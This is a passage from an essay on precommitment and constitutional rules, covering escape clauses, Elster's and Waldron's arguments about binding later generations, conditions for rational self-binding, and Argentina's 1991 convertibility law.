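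Under the rigid rule, the town loses 40 in one year out of twenty, an average of 2.0 a year. Under discretion, it loses 1 in each of the other nineteen, an average of 0.95. With the clause, the council pays 4 for a referendum in every emergency, an average of 0.2 a year. If the council also persuades voters to open the fund in 10 per cent of ordinary years, the town loses 5 each time (4 for the referendum and 1 in waste), which adds 0.475 a year. The total is 0.675, so the clause has the lowest average loss of the three.

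This depends heavily on how often the council misuses the clause. If it opens the fund in more than about 16 per cent of ordinary years, discretion is better than the clause, because the town pays for too many pointless referendums. Above about 38 per cent, even the rigid rule is better.

The result also depends on how common emergencies are. The table keeps misuse at 10 per cent.

| Chance of an emergency in a year | Rigid rule | Discretion | Escape clause |
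|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 5 per cent | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 20 per cent | 8.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The clause is best if the chance of an emergency is between about 1.4 and 11 per cent. Below this range, the council should keep the fund shut and accept the occasional disaster. Above it, emergencies are so common that the council might as well do without a rule.

A higher price deters misuse, but the town also has to pay it in real emergencies. With a referendum costing 8, the clause would do better than before only if misuse fell from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. The council can avoid this trade-off with a penalty that hurts the councillors but uses up none of the town's resources. Obstfeld gives the example of a salary cut that goes into the government's budget. If the councillors had to give up 4 of their own pay to the town whenever they opened the fund,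 and still misused it in 10 per cent of ordinary years, the town would lose only the waste, 0.095 a year.

### The same clause with different results

The 10 per cent in the council's example is fixed, but Obstfeld shows that it may change if a rule works through what other people expect. In his model, a government has fixed its exchange rate but can devalue the currency, though doing so would harm it politically. Workers and firms agree on wages before they know whether it will devalue. If they expect a devaluation, they set higher wages, which lead to more unemployment at the old exchange rate. The government then has more reason to devalue, so the expectation can come true.

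In one of Obstfeld's examples, the political cost of devaluing is just high enough that the government devalues only when it should, 13.5 per cent of the time. But with the same cost, it devalues 44.6 per cent of the time if that is what people expect. On Obstfeld's scale of losses, where the best possible commitment scores 0, the first outcome scores 1.90, the second 2.65, and a currency that can never be devalued 2.16. The clause can therefore be better or worse than the rigid rule, depending on what people expect.

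A tougher government does not necessarily avoid the problem. In another example, Obstfeld makes the government less willing to accommodate high wages and finds three possible outcomes, with losses of 0.87, 2.40 and 3.29, compared with 1.00 under the rigid rule. He concludes that if there is a serious risk of a bad outcome, it may be best to fix the exchange rate irrevocably. He adds that the right political cost is hard to set in practice because nobody knows the structure of the economy well enough.

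If Bob suspects that Alice will use an exception in her contract, he will not help her first, however good her intentions. The smoker who locks up her cigarettes doesn't have this problem, since other people's guesses about whether she will smoke don't make smoking more attractive to her.

### When there are no numbers

The council could work out the value of its clause because it knew that an emergency comes one year in twenty and costs 40. It has neither a probability nor a cost for an unforeseen event. Research could supply them only by leading somebody to think of the event, which would then no longer be unforeseen. The council could count from its records how often something happened that its rules had not anticipated. This would give it a rough idea of how often to expect surprises, but not of how bad the next one will be.

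A clause that lists permitted exceptions does not cover events missing from the list, so it would not have helped the client whose house burned down. A clause that lets the person break the commitment for a price works better because nobody has to describe the event in advance. But whoever sets the price has to assume that the person will pay it in a real emergency and not to give in to temptation. Suppose the drinker tells his friend to return his keys in exchange for 500 dollars. A father could then drive his sick child to hospital, but a man drunk enough to think driving himself home was worth 500 dollars could also get his keys back.

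A rule with a time limit requires less foresight. Dekel and colleagues point out that short contracts have an important advantage because people can anticipate the near future more easily than the distant one. A rule that lapses after two years only has to suit the circumstances of those two years. But every two years, people who dislike the rule also get a chance to drop it by letting it lapse.

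These methods make a rule safer in an emergency by making it easier to depart from. This brings back Elster's dilemma that a constitution loose enough not to become a suicide pact may no longer prevent suicide.

The dilemma is especially hard to escape when events are unforeseen. People in a frenzy rarely realize it. They think they face an unprecedented emergency, which is exactly what the framers would have included a general exception for. Because the framers could not describe these emergencies in advance, they could not say what to exclude either. An outsider who can check the facts helps. The drinker's friend, for example, can telephone the drinker's home and ask whether the child is really ill. Checking is harder when a government declares an emergency, because the government often controls much of the evidence.

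## Constraints that bind other people

Ulysses bound himself when he asked to be tied up, as does a smoker who throws out her cigarettes. Elster came to think that such self-binding hardly ever happens in politics, and that he had been wrong to describe constitutions as if it did. A government that declares an emergency mostly suspends other people's rights, and it sets aside a constitution that other people wrote.

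### How Elster changed his mind

In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits a comment on his 1979 book by his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip. Seip said that politicians never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He adds that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

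One of his examples comes from the French Revolution. In the summer of 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Paris and Versailles, where the National Assembly had begun work on a constitution. The constitution it completed two years later barred the king from bringing regular troops within 30,000 toises (about 58 kilometres) of the legislature without its consent. This rule constrained the king rather than the assembly that wrote it.

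Elster also withdrew his suggestion that an electorate binds itself by voting only every few years. Rothwell quotes him as saying, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." Elster had explained a practice by its useful effects without showing that anyone adopted it to get those effects, a mistake known as unsupported functional explanation. A drinker may stay sober all week because a flood has swept away the bridge to the pub, but he hasn't bound himself. Infrequent elections may likewise steady an electorate by accident.

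His broader argument against constitutional self-binding has four steps.

1. People bind themselves only if those who choose a constraint are also those it constrains.
2. The people who write a constitution are mostly not the people it constrains.
3. A society might still count as binding itself if it were a single agent, with one part fit to govern the rest.
4. A society has no such part.

The people who write a constitution differ from the people it binds, partly because constitutions outlast their writers. But the two groups can differ even on the day of adoption. Suppose 51 of 100 delegates want strong protection for landowners and expect public opinion to turn against them. They adopt a clause that only two thirds of a later assembly can repeal. Ten years later, 60 of 100 members want to tax land but don't have the votes to repeal the clause. The clause restrains the 51 delegates' opponents,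 while the delegates themselves gave up nothing they wanted.

The last step rests on a comparison between society and a divided individual. Elster thinks a person is not perfectly unified, but that one part of her can plan for the long term and restrain the impulsive parts. A drinker, for example, can decide about driving better at seven o'clock than at midnight. Society, by contrast, "has neither an ego nor an id", as Elster puts it. Landowners and tenants may both claim to speak for the general interest, and neither group is by nature better placed to judge it.

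### The exceptions

Elster allowed that some constitutional rules come closer to self-binding. For example, the Hungarian parliament of 1989–90 rewrote the constitution while also serving as the ordinary legislature, and it created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. Even this was only partly self-binding, because few of the members who voted for the court in October 1989 kept their seats in the free elections the following spring.

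The French assembly also restrained itself in May 1791, when it voted to make its own members ineligible for the next legislature. But royalists who had little hope of re-election supported the ban because it also kept out their rivals. Their motive fits Seip's claim that people in politics try only to bind others.

Another exception covers restrictions that a later generation would welcome. If people in fifty years would be glad that nobody can postpone an election, the rule does for them what they would have done for themselves. It is hard to tell which restrictions qualify because, as Elster pointed out in 1979, almost any upbringing can produce adults who approve of it, and the same is true of a constitution. People who have lived under a monarchy all their lives may be fond of it because they have known nothing else.

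The last exception is a rule that people adopt against others and later keep to restrain themselves. Suppose a parliament wants to slow down the king's ministers, so it requires two votes, a month apart, on every law. A century later the ministers answer to parliament, but members keep the delay because it stops them from legislating in a panic. Elster's original definition of self-binding required an act, so members who debated repeal and voted against it have a better claim to have bound themselves than members who never thought about the rule.

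### The price of binding someone else

In his review of *Ulysses Unbound*, Scott Shapiro answers Seip by pointing to contracts. People who want to bind others usually have to accept a constraint in return. A tenant who wants the landlord to hold the rent for three years will probably have to promise to stay that long. So even if everyone in politics wants only to bind others, many will end up binding themselves.

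Suppose two political parties alternate in government. The one in power gains 3 by censoring its opponent, and the opponent loses 10. A party that expects to govern half the time therefore loses 3.5 on average (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5). Both parties do better under a constitution that forbids censorship, although each would prefer a ban that applied only to the other.

A party that expects to govern more often has less reason to accept the ban on censorship. If it governs a share p of the time, its average payoff from censorship is 3p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 0.77. So a party that expects to be in power four years out of five will refuse the ban. Such bargains are therefore easiest to reach when nobody knows who will win, and they fail when one group is confident of lasting control.

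This is strategic precommitment of the kind Alice needed with Bob. Neither party expects to act rashly, and each accepts the ban in exchange for the other's restraint. It shows that Seip's "never" is too strong, but it covers only people who take part in the bargain. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and that the clause could not be amended until then. Delegates on both sides made concessions, but the enslaved people harmed by the agreement had no part in the negotiations.

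People who sign a contract must also be able to refuse it. Louis XVI formally accepted the French constitution in September 1791, less than three months after his failed attempt to flee the country. His acceptance is weak evidence that he had agreed to keep his troops away.

### Rules that make a decision possible

The theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutions without assuming that the people bound by them had agreed to anything. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asked how a constitutional convention can pre-empt later consent if government rests on consent, and why a minority of citizens should be able to block amendments. His answer, as Kis reconstructs it, is that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled on a way of deciding.

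Suppose 60 citizens out of 100 want to replace majority voting with a two-thirds requirement. The proposal passes under majority voting but fails under the two-thirds rule, so nobody can say what the group has decided unless it already has a rule for changing its rules. If every losing side could dispute the procedure again, no vote would settle anything. Holmes concluded that founders who entrench a procedure enable later generations to do more. He compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrict how people speak but also make it possible to say things.

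Waldron replied that this is different from precommitment. Someone who precommits wants to exclude particular decisions, as Ulysses excluded steering for the beach, whereas someone who settles on a voting procedure accepts whatever decision it produces. Waldron called settling on a procedure "procedural pre-decision".

The distinction is fair, though many procedures favour some outcomes. The American constitution gives every state two senators, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. This procedural rule was also a victory for the small states, and a later majority cannot easily undo it.

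Other writers extend Holmes's argument from procedures to rights. Rothwell quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguishes conditions that enable democracy from conditions that constrain it. Meaningful elections plainly require a right to vote, and probably a right to criticise the government. Which other rights democracy requires depends on what democracy is. Someone who thinks it means majority rule will add few, while someone who thinks it also means equal respect for each citizen may include a full bill of rights. Rothwell objects that calling those rights preconditions assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

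Holmes's argument is therefore strongest for a small core of rules, such as those on how a vote takes place and who may take part. It gives later generations a reason to have some settled procedure, but not a reason to keep the one they inherited, especially if they have no realistic way to replace it.

### One people over time

Another way to close the gap between authors and subjects is to claim that they are the same. On this view, the American people of 1787 and the American people today are one people at two times, just as Ulysses was one man before and during the Sirens' song. Ronald Dworkin, whom Rothwell quotes, compared belonging to a political community to belonging to a team. A citizen shares in her country's acts even if she voted against them, just as a player shares in her team's defeat even if she played well.

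Thomas Jefferson had rejected the idea long before. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he asked whether one generation has the right to bind another, a question he thought nobody had yet raised on either side of the Atlantic. He considered it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no rights over it. Usufruct is a legal right to use a property and enjoy what it yields without owning it. He concluded that each generation may govern itself as it likes while it lives, and that every constitution and every law naturally expires with the generation that made it.

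From mortality tables, he calculated that about half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead within nineteen years, and he proposed that laws, constitutions and public debts should all lapse after that time. He anticipated the reply that people who don't repeal a law have in effect agreed to it, but argued that a power of repeal is not equivalent to an expiry date, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representation may be unequal or corrupt, and many obstacles stand in the way of a formal vote.

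According to a Coursera course on Jefferson, Madison and most later commentators thought the scheme impractical. Madison also disagreed with its principle. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his reply that the living have a title to the earth only "in its natural State", and that the improvements made by the dead "form a charge against the living" who benefit from them. In a short Federalist Society video, *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the legal scholar Ilan Wurman applies this argument to the constitution itself, which he treats as an improvement that Americans have inherited.

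Madison's argument works well for debts. Residents who still use a bridge their grandparents borrowed to build can reasonably be asked to help repay the loan. It is harder to see why benefiting from an improvement should oblige anyone to leave it unaltered, since a family that inherits a house and its mortgage is still free to alter the house.

Waldron finds it hard to believe that generations who never met are one self with a single power of choice. Even if they were, that wouldn't show whether the judgment of 1787 or today's should prevail, just as a woman's being the same person at thirty and at sixty doesn't show which of her opinions should prevail when they differ. Ulysses's earlier judgment prevails because his later one is made under a spell, so a defender of constitutions still has to show that something is wrong with the later generation's judgment.

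### When people disagree about rights

The drinker's friend can refuse to return the keys because the two of them agreed beforehand that the drinker's judgment would be worse by midnight. Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, describes a case that lacks this justification. A woman who has long wavered between faith and doubt settles firmly on faith. She locks up her library of theology and sceptical philosophy, gives a friend the key and tells him never to return it. Some months later her doubts revive and she asks for it back. She is sober and has thought about the matter, so if the friend refuses, he is taking sides in an argument she is still having with herself rather than protecting her from impaired judgment.

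Disagreements about rights resemble her case more than the drinker's. One generation may conclude in good faith that free speech includes unlimited spending on political campaigns, and the next may conclude in equally good faith that it doesn't. As Kis summarises Waldron's objection, only the distribution of views has changed, which gives nobody a reason to treat the founders' majority as the true voice of the community and the later majority as a lapse.

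Waldron accepts that electorates sometimes panic. But panics pass, so a rule that makes legislators wait would deal with them while leaving the final decision to the majority. He also rejects the assumption that majorities will prey on minorities unless someone stops them, because if citizens were that predatory, it would be odd to trust the ones who write constitutions.

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, limits his argument against letting courts strike down laws to societies with working democratic institutions, working courts, a general commitment to rights, and disagreement about what those rights are. A country where most people are content to deprive a religious minority of the vote lacks that general commitment to rights. A delay of a few months would not help the minority there, because the majority's hostility would outlast it.

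People also disagree about whether judges or a majority of legislators should settle questions of rights. If disagreement rules out binding people to a court, it seems to rule out binding them to a legislature as well. Waldron answers that majority voting has a special claim because it gives each person's opinion the same weight. That makes it a fair procedure among people who disagree, although its fairness is little evidence that its decisions will be good.

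### Binding people to a better procedure

Kis applies the same point to legislatures. A few hundred representatives may pass a law that most citizens oppose, and they take no orders from the people who elected them. Rousseau concluded that a people who accept laws from representatives have put themselves into servitude. Waldron disagrees, but Kis argues that Waldron's objections to courts lead to Rousseau's conclusion. Defending representative government therefore requires a version of precommitment that holds even when people disagree.

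Kis's version replaces the contrast between a lucid earlier self and a deluded later one with a comparison of decision procedures. If one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions, people have a reason to bind themselves to it even if they will always be perfectly rational. Kis calls this an epistemic asymmetry between procedures.

People who disagree about which decisions are correct can still agree about which procedure is more reliable, because they can assess some of the evidence without settling that disagreement. Two relatives may disagree about a patient's diagnosis but agree that a doctor who has studied the scans is a better judge than one who hasn't.

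Kis tests the idea on the choice between an elected assembly and a direct vote of all citizens. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet appears to favour the direct vote. If voters judge independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. Among 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, and with millions of such voters it would almost never be wrong.

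The result depends on each voter being right more than 50 per cent of the time however large the group becomes, and Kis doubts that this happens. Learning about an issue takes time, and it improves the outcome only if the voter's own ballot is decisive, which is almost never the case in a large electorate. So most people can reasonably remain fairly ignorant. Their mistakes often lean in the same direction instead of cancelling out. For instance, people who don't notice all the taxes they pay tend to underestimate what public services cost, so they vote for more of them than they otherwise would. If 10,001 voters are each right 48 per cent of the time, the majority is almost always wrong.

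Representatives are in a better position because politics is their job, public money pays for their advisers, and a single vote in an assembly may be decisive. They can also hold a structured debate, which millions of people can't. Kis adds that the need to win elections gives them a reason to listen to groups they would otherwise ignore, including people whose way of life is unfamiliar to them.

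If a community chose a procedure that is at least as reliable as any feasible alternative, someone who loses a vote has evidence that it is trying in good faith to treat her as an equal, even when she thinks its decision was wrong. If it chose a less reliable procedure that happens to suit the majority, she has reason to suspect bias. On this account, people can have a reason to accept a rule whether or not they wrote it.

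Equal treatment alone is not enough for Kis, however. He considers the argument that, because a single vote almost never changes a result, it does not matter whether citizens have any control over their representatives as long as the law treats everybody equally. If that were so, nobody would have grounds to object to a machine that reversed the results of some ballots at random, because it would treat every voter alike. Kis thinks the argument is fallacious. People vote to make their votes count for something, and a system of self-government has to respect that.

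Kis hopes to defend courts in the same way, but his reasoning is harder to apply to them. If nine judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for an assembly of 101 members with the same ability. Each judge would have to be right 80 per cent of the time to match the assembly. Judges might be that reliable, because they hear evidence at length and don't face an angry electorate. The assembly's figure is also too high, because legislators who vote with their party are not making 101 independent judgments. Whether judges or legislators are more reliable therefore depends on facts about particular institutions, and people who disagree about rights often disagree about those facts too.

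The best procedure available in 1787 may not be the best today. Later generations have seen more constitutions succeed and fail than the founders had, so they should be better judges of procedures. Kis's argument for keeping a reliable procedure is an equally good argument for replacing it when they find a better one.

### Commitments that nobody chose

Rothwell rejects what she calls the agent-dependent condition, the assumption that a commitment must be self-imposed. She thinks critics and defenders both mistakenly accept it. Critics say that inherited rules are not commitments because the people living under them did not choose them, and defenders try to show that those people did choose them.

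In her view, a commitment is a relation between actions or beliefs. If Adam believes that every word of the Bible is literally true, he is committed to believing that the world was created in six days. He can accept that belief, give up his literalism or stop caring whether his beliefs are consistent, but he cannot make literalism compatible with an older world. Adam did not create this connection, and it would hold for anyone who shared his belief.

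Some of these connections come from nature. Rothwell imagines Beet, who lives in a fertile region with little game, and Bot, who lives in the Arctic. Beet's community has to settle and farm, while Bot's has to follow migrating animals. Neither chose the climate, but each is committed to what survival there requires. Other connections exist only because people maintain them, such as the link between an act and its punishment in criminal law. A society can dissolve these, although an individual usually can't.

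A constitution creates social connections. It settles what counts as a valid law and what counts as an abuse of power, even for people who never voted on it. Rothwell concludes that binding others is no obstacle to treating constitutions as precommitments. She accepts that constitutional constraints are undemocratic and says this is their purpose. She values democracy mainly because asking people what they want helps keep a society together, and she thinks people can make decisions that threaten it. She also prefers open conflict between constitution and majority to a definition of democracy that hides the conflict, because people who believe that democratic decisions must be good may stop criticising them.

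Rothwell is right that people can have obligations they never chose. A child born in France is subject to French law, and a newly elected president inherits treaties she voted against. But Rothwell's account doesn't say when it is acceptable to create such obligations for others. One of her examples is a caste society, where people can never enjoy the privileges of a class they weren't born into. In her sense, members of the lowest caste are committed by the society's rules, but they still have every reason to object to them. Rothwell grants that Jefferson and Waldron may be right to call it unfair when one generation binds another.

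Her account also leaves out Ulysses' consent, which made the ropes acceptable. The sailors could ignore his screams with a clear conscience because he had asked them to. A legislature that restricts people who never asked to be restricted needs a different justification.

### When a rule may bind people who did not choose it

Consent, where it exists, is the best justification for binding other people. Two parties that agree not to censor each other have no complaint when the ban applies to them. But consent requires a real chance to refuse, and nobody now alive voted on the American Bill of Rights. Madison thought that people who don't object to an established constitution have tacitly accepted it. Jefferson saw that this is convincing only if objecting could achieve something.

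Without consent, a rule can still be justified by its benefit to those it binds. Elster's standard, that a later generation would welcome the restriction, is the right one if applied with some care. The founders' confidence that their descendants will be grateful is weak evidence that a rule meets it. It is better evidence if people who have lived under other arrangements, or who have recently considered repeal, still want the rule. Holmes's core of procedures does well by this standard, because people who disagree about almost everything else can still use an agreed way of making decisions. Rights to speak and vote also do well, because people need them to say whether they want to keep the other rules.

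Reciprocity gives some further protection, since people who must live under their own rule will be less tempted to write a harsh one. But reciprocity is easy to fake. A vegetarian majority that bans meat is bound by the ban like everyone else, but gives up nothing. The protection depends on whether the rule stops the people who wrote it from doing something they might want to do. The ban on censorship meets this condition because each party expects to be tempted to censor when it holds power.

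These justifications can all fail without anyone noticing at the time. People may misjudge what their successors will want, and a fair bargain between two parties may become unfair when a third appears. The people who live under a rule therefore need a practical way to change it. In the United States, amending the constitution requires the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block any proposal, and the 13 least populous contain less than 5 per cent of the population. A later generation that tries to use its right to revise the constitution is therefore unlikely to succeed.

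Sweden has an easier procedure. Parliament can amend the constitution by a simple majority, but it must pass the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. A majority that acts in a panic therefore has to face the voters before the amendment takes effect. This is close to the delay Waldron was willing to accept, and it binds later generations only until they can hold an election and a second vote.

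Delay does little to protect a minority from a patient majority that wants to harm it. A rule that requires two thirds or three quarters of the votes gives such a minority a veto, but a privileged minority can use the same veto to keep its privileges.

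## When precommitment is rational

The form of a constraint, such as a two-thirds rule, does not show whether adopting it makes sense. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of his 2000 book, Elster notes that most people would rather have more money than less, and more jobs and marriage partners to choose from. The presumption is therefore against precommitment, and anyone who gives up options needs a reason why their case is different.

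The arguments about rigidity, unforeseen events and binding others suggest seven conditions for having a reason to precommit. The list combines ideas from several authors, but none of them proposed it as a whole.

1. Without the constraint, the later choice will be distorted in a predictable direction. This is Elster's original case for self-binding.
2. The decision to bind is not itself distorted. Elster raised this problem in his article for lawyers, and Przeworski and Limongi (1993) turned it into an objection to self-binding by governments.
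3. The expected loss from the distortion is larger than the rigidity cost. Rogoff worked out this comparison for central bankers, and Amador and colleagues did so for savers.
4. The device holds when the temptation comes and is affordable when the person adopts it. The second half is one of Elster's criteria of 1979, and John's defaulting savers show why the first half matters.
5. Exceptions are possible, but not at the sole word of the tempted party. Waldron's friend with the car keys and the economists' escape clauses both point to this.
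6. People who are bound without having chosen it have consented, benefit from the rule or can seek its revision. Jefferson and Waldron pressed the complaint that this condition answers.
7. No milder means would do. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, gives the main argument for it, which is that a firm decision can often do the work of a device.

### Distorted later, clear-headed now

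People can change their minds without their judgment being distorted. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) describes Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive but has noticed how slightly older boys behave around them and expects to be the same in a few years. Verbeek thinks Mark should not bind his future self, because what is good for a boy of sixteen differs from what is good for a boy of eleven, and Mark has no reason to think he will judge badly what is good for him then. By contrast, a man walking home past a bar full of his friends has reason to doubt the judgment he will make when they call him over.

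Distortion is a necessary condition for rational precommitment if it includes certain incentives as well as clouded judgment. Alice's judgment is clear when she breaks her promise to Bob, and so is that of Kydland and Prescott's officials when they allow inflation, but their incentives at that point lead to a result they would earlier have made sacrifices to avoid. Without any distortion, binding merely imposes today's opinion on a later self who may know better.

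Knowing the direction of the distortion is less important. Suppose the patient's craving makes him take too many painkillers on some days, while fear of addiction makes him take too few on others. An upper limit prevents only the first mistake, but a fixed dose prevents both.

Przeworski and Limongi ask why Ulysses would bind himself if he could already hear the Sirens' song. If the song moved him, he would steer for the beach at once, and if it didn't, he would have little reason to fear it later. They argue that governments are in the same position, so "their pre-commitment will not be optimal".

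That may be true, but an imperfect commitment can still be better than none. Suppose the patient's craving will add 0.4 to his dose on the day, and already adds 0.2 to the dose he thinks right when he talks to the pharmacist. The best upper limit is 0.6, but he asks for 1.0. His average loss is then 0.117, compared with 0.075 under the best limit and 0.160 if he had the whole supply. He feels half the craving when he chooses the limit, yet it still gives him half the benefit of the best one. He would see no point in a limit only if he felt the full craving while talking to the pharmacist.

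A person's judgment need not be perfectly clear when they bind themselves, as long as the force that pulls on them then is the same one they will face later, and weaker. If a different force is at work when they bind themselves, the commitment can be worse than none, as it was for the father who signed away the family house in a fury.

### More good than harm

Whether distortion outweighs the cost of rigidity depends on the break-even point between bias and uncertainty, and a rule-maker who faces unforeseen events has no reliable figure for uncertainty. This is a serious objection to treating the comparison as a calculation. She still has to make the comparison, though, because leaving the choice open also relies on a guess about what will happen. The condition is necessary for anyone who judges rules by their results, even if they can only meet it roughly.

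A rule that was rational to adopt can later become worse than having no rule. Suppose the patient asks for a limit of 0.6, which is right for his craving of 0.4, and a year later the craving has faded to 0.1. Under the old limit he now loses 0.027 on average, almost three times the 0.010 he would lose with the whole supply.

A commitment device that sometimes fails can still help with self-control, but one meant to influence somebody else may have to reach a certain level of reliability before it has any effect. A smoker whose device fails one night in four still smokes less than she would have without it. Suppose, however, that Bob loses 4 by helping Alice and gains 10 if she returns the favour. He will help only if he thinks the chance that she keeps her word is above 40 per cent. A contract that raises his estimate to only 30 per cent achieves nothing, while one that raises it to 50 per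 cent achieves as much as one that makes him certain.

How much it is worth paying to precommit depends on how serious the problem is. A heavy smoker may sensibly pay for an expensive clinic that would be a waste of money for someone who smokes only at parties.

### Ways out, other people and milder means

Cortés's decision to sink his boats is the best argument against allowing exceptions. Sánchez-Cuenca points out that this was risky even for a man who wanted to fight, since it would have been safer to have a way out if things went badly. But Cortés's men would not have given up the thought of withdrawing on his orders alone, so he had to remove the means. A precommitment therefore doesn't strictly need exceptions. They matter little when a mistake would be minor and brief, as when a smoker throws out a packet she can replace in the morning. The longer a rule lasts and the more is at stake,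 the stronger the case for a way out.

If a precommitment has an escape clause, the tempted party's word alone should not be enough to invoke it, because the rule would then be only advice. An outsider need not have the final say, however. In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule its central banker by itself, but only at a loss. Under the Trade Act of 1974, the U.S. Congress kept the power to reject any trade agreement the president negotiated, but it had to vote on the whole agreement without amending it, so members could no longer protect one industry at a time.

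A government that binds other people may be acting rationally from its own point of view. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a government of religious fanatics that writes Sunday closing into the constitution. It gives up nothing, since it wants the shops shut anyway, and future governments have to enforce its preference. Whether the people bound consent or benefit is an ethical question that doesn't affect whether the rule is rational for the government itself. But people who defend such a rule usually claim that it is good for the country, and then the shopkeepers' losses count too. That claim has to be justified to the people bound, whereas a smoker who binds only herself needs no such justification. There is no sharp threshold for how much consent, benefit or room for revision is enough.

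Andreou argues that spending resources to remove or penalise options may be "needlessly roundabout", because rational people can resolve on a course and follow it through. Verbeek partly agrees. He thinks plans work because people do not normally reconsider them without new information, so the man passing the bar may only need to decide beforehand to go home. The man would need a physical device if he expected to break his plan.

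Requiring proof that milder means have failed is dangerous when the first failure may be fatal, as it was for the sailors who died on the Sirens' beach. A smoker can safely try a resolution first, since if it fails she has only smoked a few more cigarettes, and after five failures she has evidence that resolutions don't work for her. The requirement works best as a presumption in favor of milder means that grows stronger as the device becomes more burdensome, so nobody needs to justify putting an alarm clock across the room.

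### Argentina ties its money to the dollar

In early 1991 prices in Argentina were rising by 27 per cent a month, enough to multiply them more than seventeenfold in a year. On 27 March Congress passed the convertibility law, which entitled people to exchange the national currency for dollars at a fixed rate. After a change of notes in 1992, one peso was worth one dollar. The central bank had in principle to back all the money it issued with foreign reserves, so it could no longer print money to cover the government's deficits.

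The IMF made five successive financing agreements with Argentina in the following decade, although Argentina drew no money under the 1998 agreement. *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), a report for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office by a team headed by Shinji Takagi, examines the IMF's role in the events and collects the figures in this table.

| Year | Inflation, December to December (%) | Growth of output (%) | Public debt (% of yearly output) |
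|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 84.0 | 10.5 | 34.8 |
| 1993 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 30.6 |
| 1995 | 1.6 | −2.8 | 36.7 |
| 1997 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 37.7 |
| 1999 | −1.8 | −3.4 | 47.6 |
| 2000 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 50.9 |
| 2001 | −1.5 | −4.4 | 62.2 |
| 2002 | 41.0 | −10.9 | not given |

The law achieved its aim within two years. Growth averaged nearly 6 per cent a year from 1991 to 1998, although in 1996 some IMF staff were already worried about high unemployment.

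The case for binding was strong in Argentina in 1991. After more than a decade of high inflation, it was easy to predict that policy would err towards inflation, and several milder attempts to stabilise prices had failed. Congress acted in an emergency, which on Przeworski and Limongi's argument should have produced a bad commitment. But a public that has just lived through hyperinflation wants stable money, so the pressure of the emergency counteracted the temptation to inflate.

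The emergency did narrow people's attention. The IMF's staff at first treated the law as a way to stop inflation and did little to analyse whether it suited Argentina in the longer term, though much of the information they needed was available. A country that ties its currency to another's does best if the two trade heavily and have booms and recessions at the same time. Argentina's trade was only about 16 per cent of its output, only about 15 per cent of that trade was with the United States, and the two economies did not move closely together. The law's rigidity was therefore likely from the start to do a lot of harm, but the risk was worth taking in 1991 because the alternative was so bad.

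### What the law left open

The law stopped the government from printing money but not from borrowing it. Argentina missed the deficit target it had agreed with the IMF in every year from 1994 on, and the IMF kept its agreements going by waiving or loosening the targets. The official deficits also left out old obligations that the courts ordered the state to honour, such as unpaid pensions. Together with other debts outside the budget, these averaged more than 2 per cent of output a year between 1993 and 1999. Provincial governments also ran deficits, and the federal government repeatedly bailed them out.

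This mattered more than it would have in a country with an ordinary currency. Because the central bank could not create money freely, the government needed spare borrowing capacity to get through a recession or rescue the banks. It used up much of that capacity in good years. The device prevented what it was designed to prevent, but the same political pressure to spend led the government to borrow instead.

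Several shocks hit Argentina in quick succession from the second half of 1998. Investors withdrew from poorer countries after Russia defaulted, the prices of oil and other commodities fell, the dollar rose against the euro, and in January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall. The law made no provision for such shocks, although they were not unforeseen in the strict sense, since currencies and commodity prices had often fallen before.

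A country with its own currency can let it lose value, which makes its exports cheaper abroad. Argentina could get the same effect only if wages and prices fell at home. Consumer prices did fall by about 4 per cent between the end of 1998 and the end of 2001. But over the same period the peso, adjusted for inflation, rose about 8 per cent against the currencies of Argentina's trading partners because it followed the dollar up. Output shrank by more than 8 per cent.

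In 2001 the Argentine government began improvising exceptions to its promise to keep the peso fixed to the dollar. It announced that the peso would later follow the average of the dollar and the euro, and in the meantime it subsidised exporters and charged importers to imitate the effect. Investors took these measures as signs of desperation. There was no agreed procedure for exceptions, so the government alone decided when to take relief, even though it was the party that most needed it. Each step made people doubt the rest of the promise.

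### The price of leaving

Congress could have repealed the law, but the damage from repeal would have been severe enough to keep Argentina to it. The law was designed this way, because an easy exit would have made the promise hard to believe in 1991. The potential damage grew as people came to rely on the fixed rate. At one peso to the dollar, a teacher who earned 1,000 pesos a month and owed 30,000 dollars on her flat owed thirty months' pay. At 3.4 pesos to the dollar, the rate at the end of 2002, she would have owed 102 months' pay.

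In hindsight, the evaluators saw two better times to leave. The first was early 1994, when inflation was falling and the peso was becoming cheaper abroad. The second was 1996 and most of 1997, when lenders evidently did not expect a crash. They asked for at most two percentage points more interest on pesos than on dollars, roughly enough to cover a one-in-ten chance of losing a fifth of their money in a year. The evaluators call this second period perhaps the last chance to leave without very high costs, though they add that leaving was never easy and that nobody can show rigorously what would have happened otherwise.

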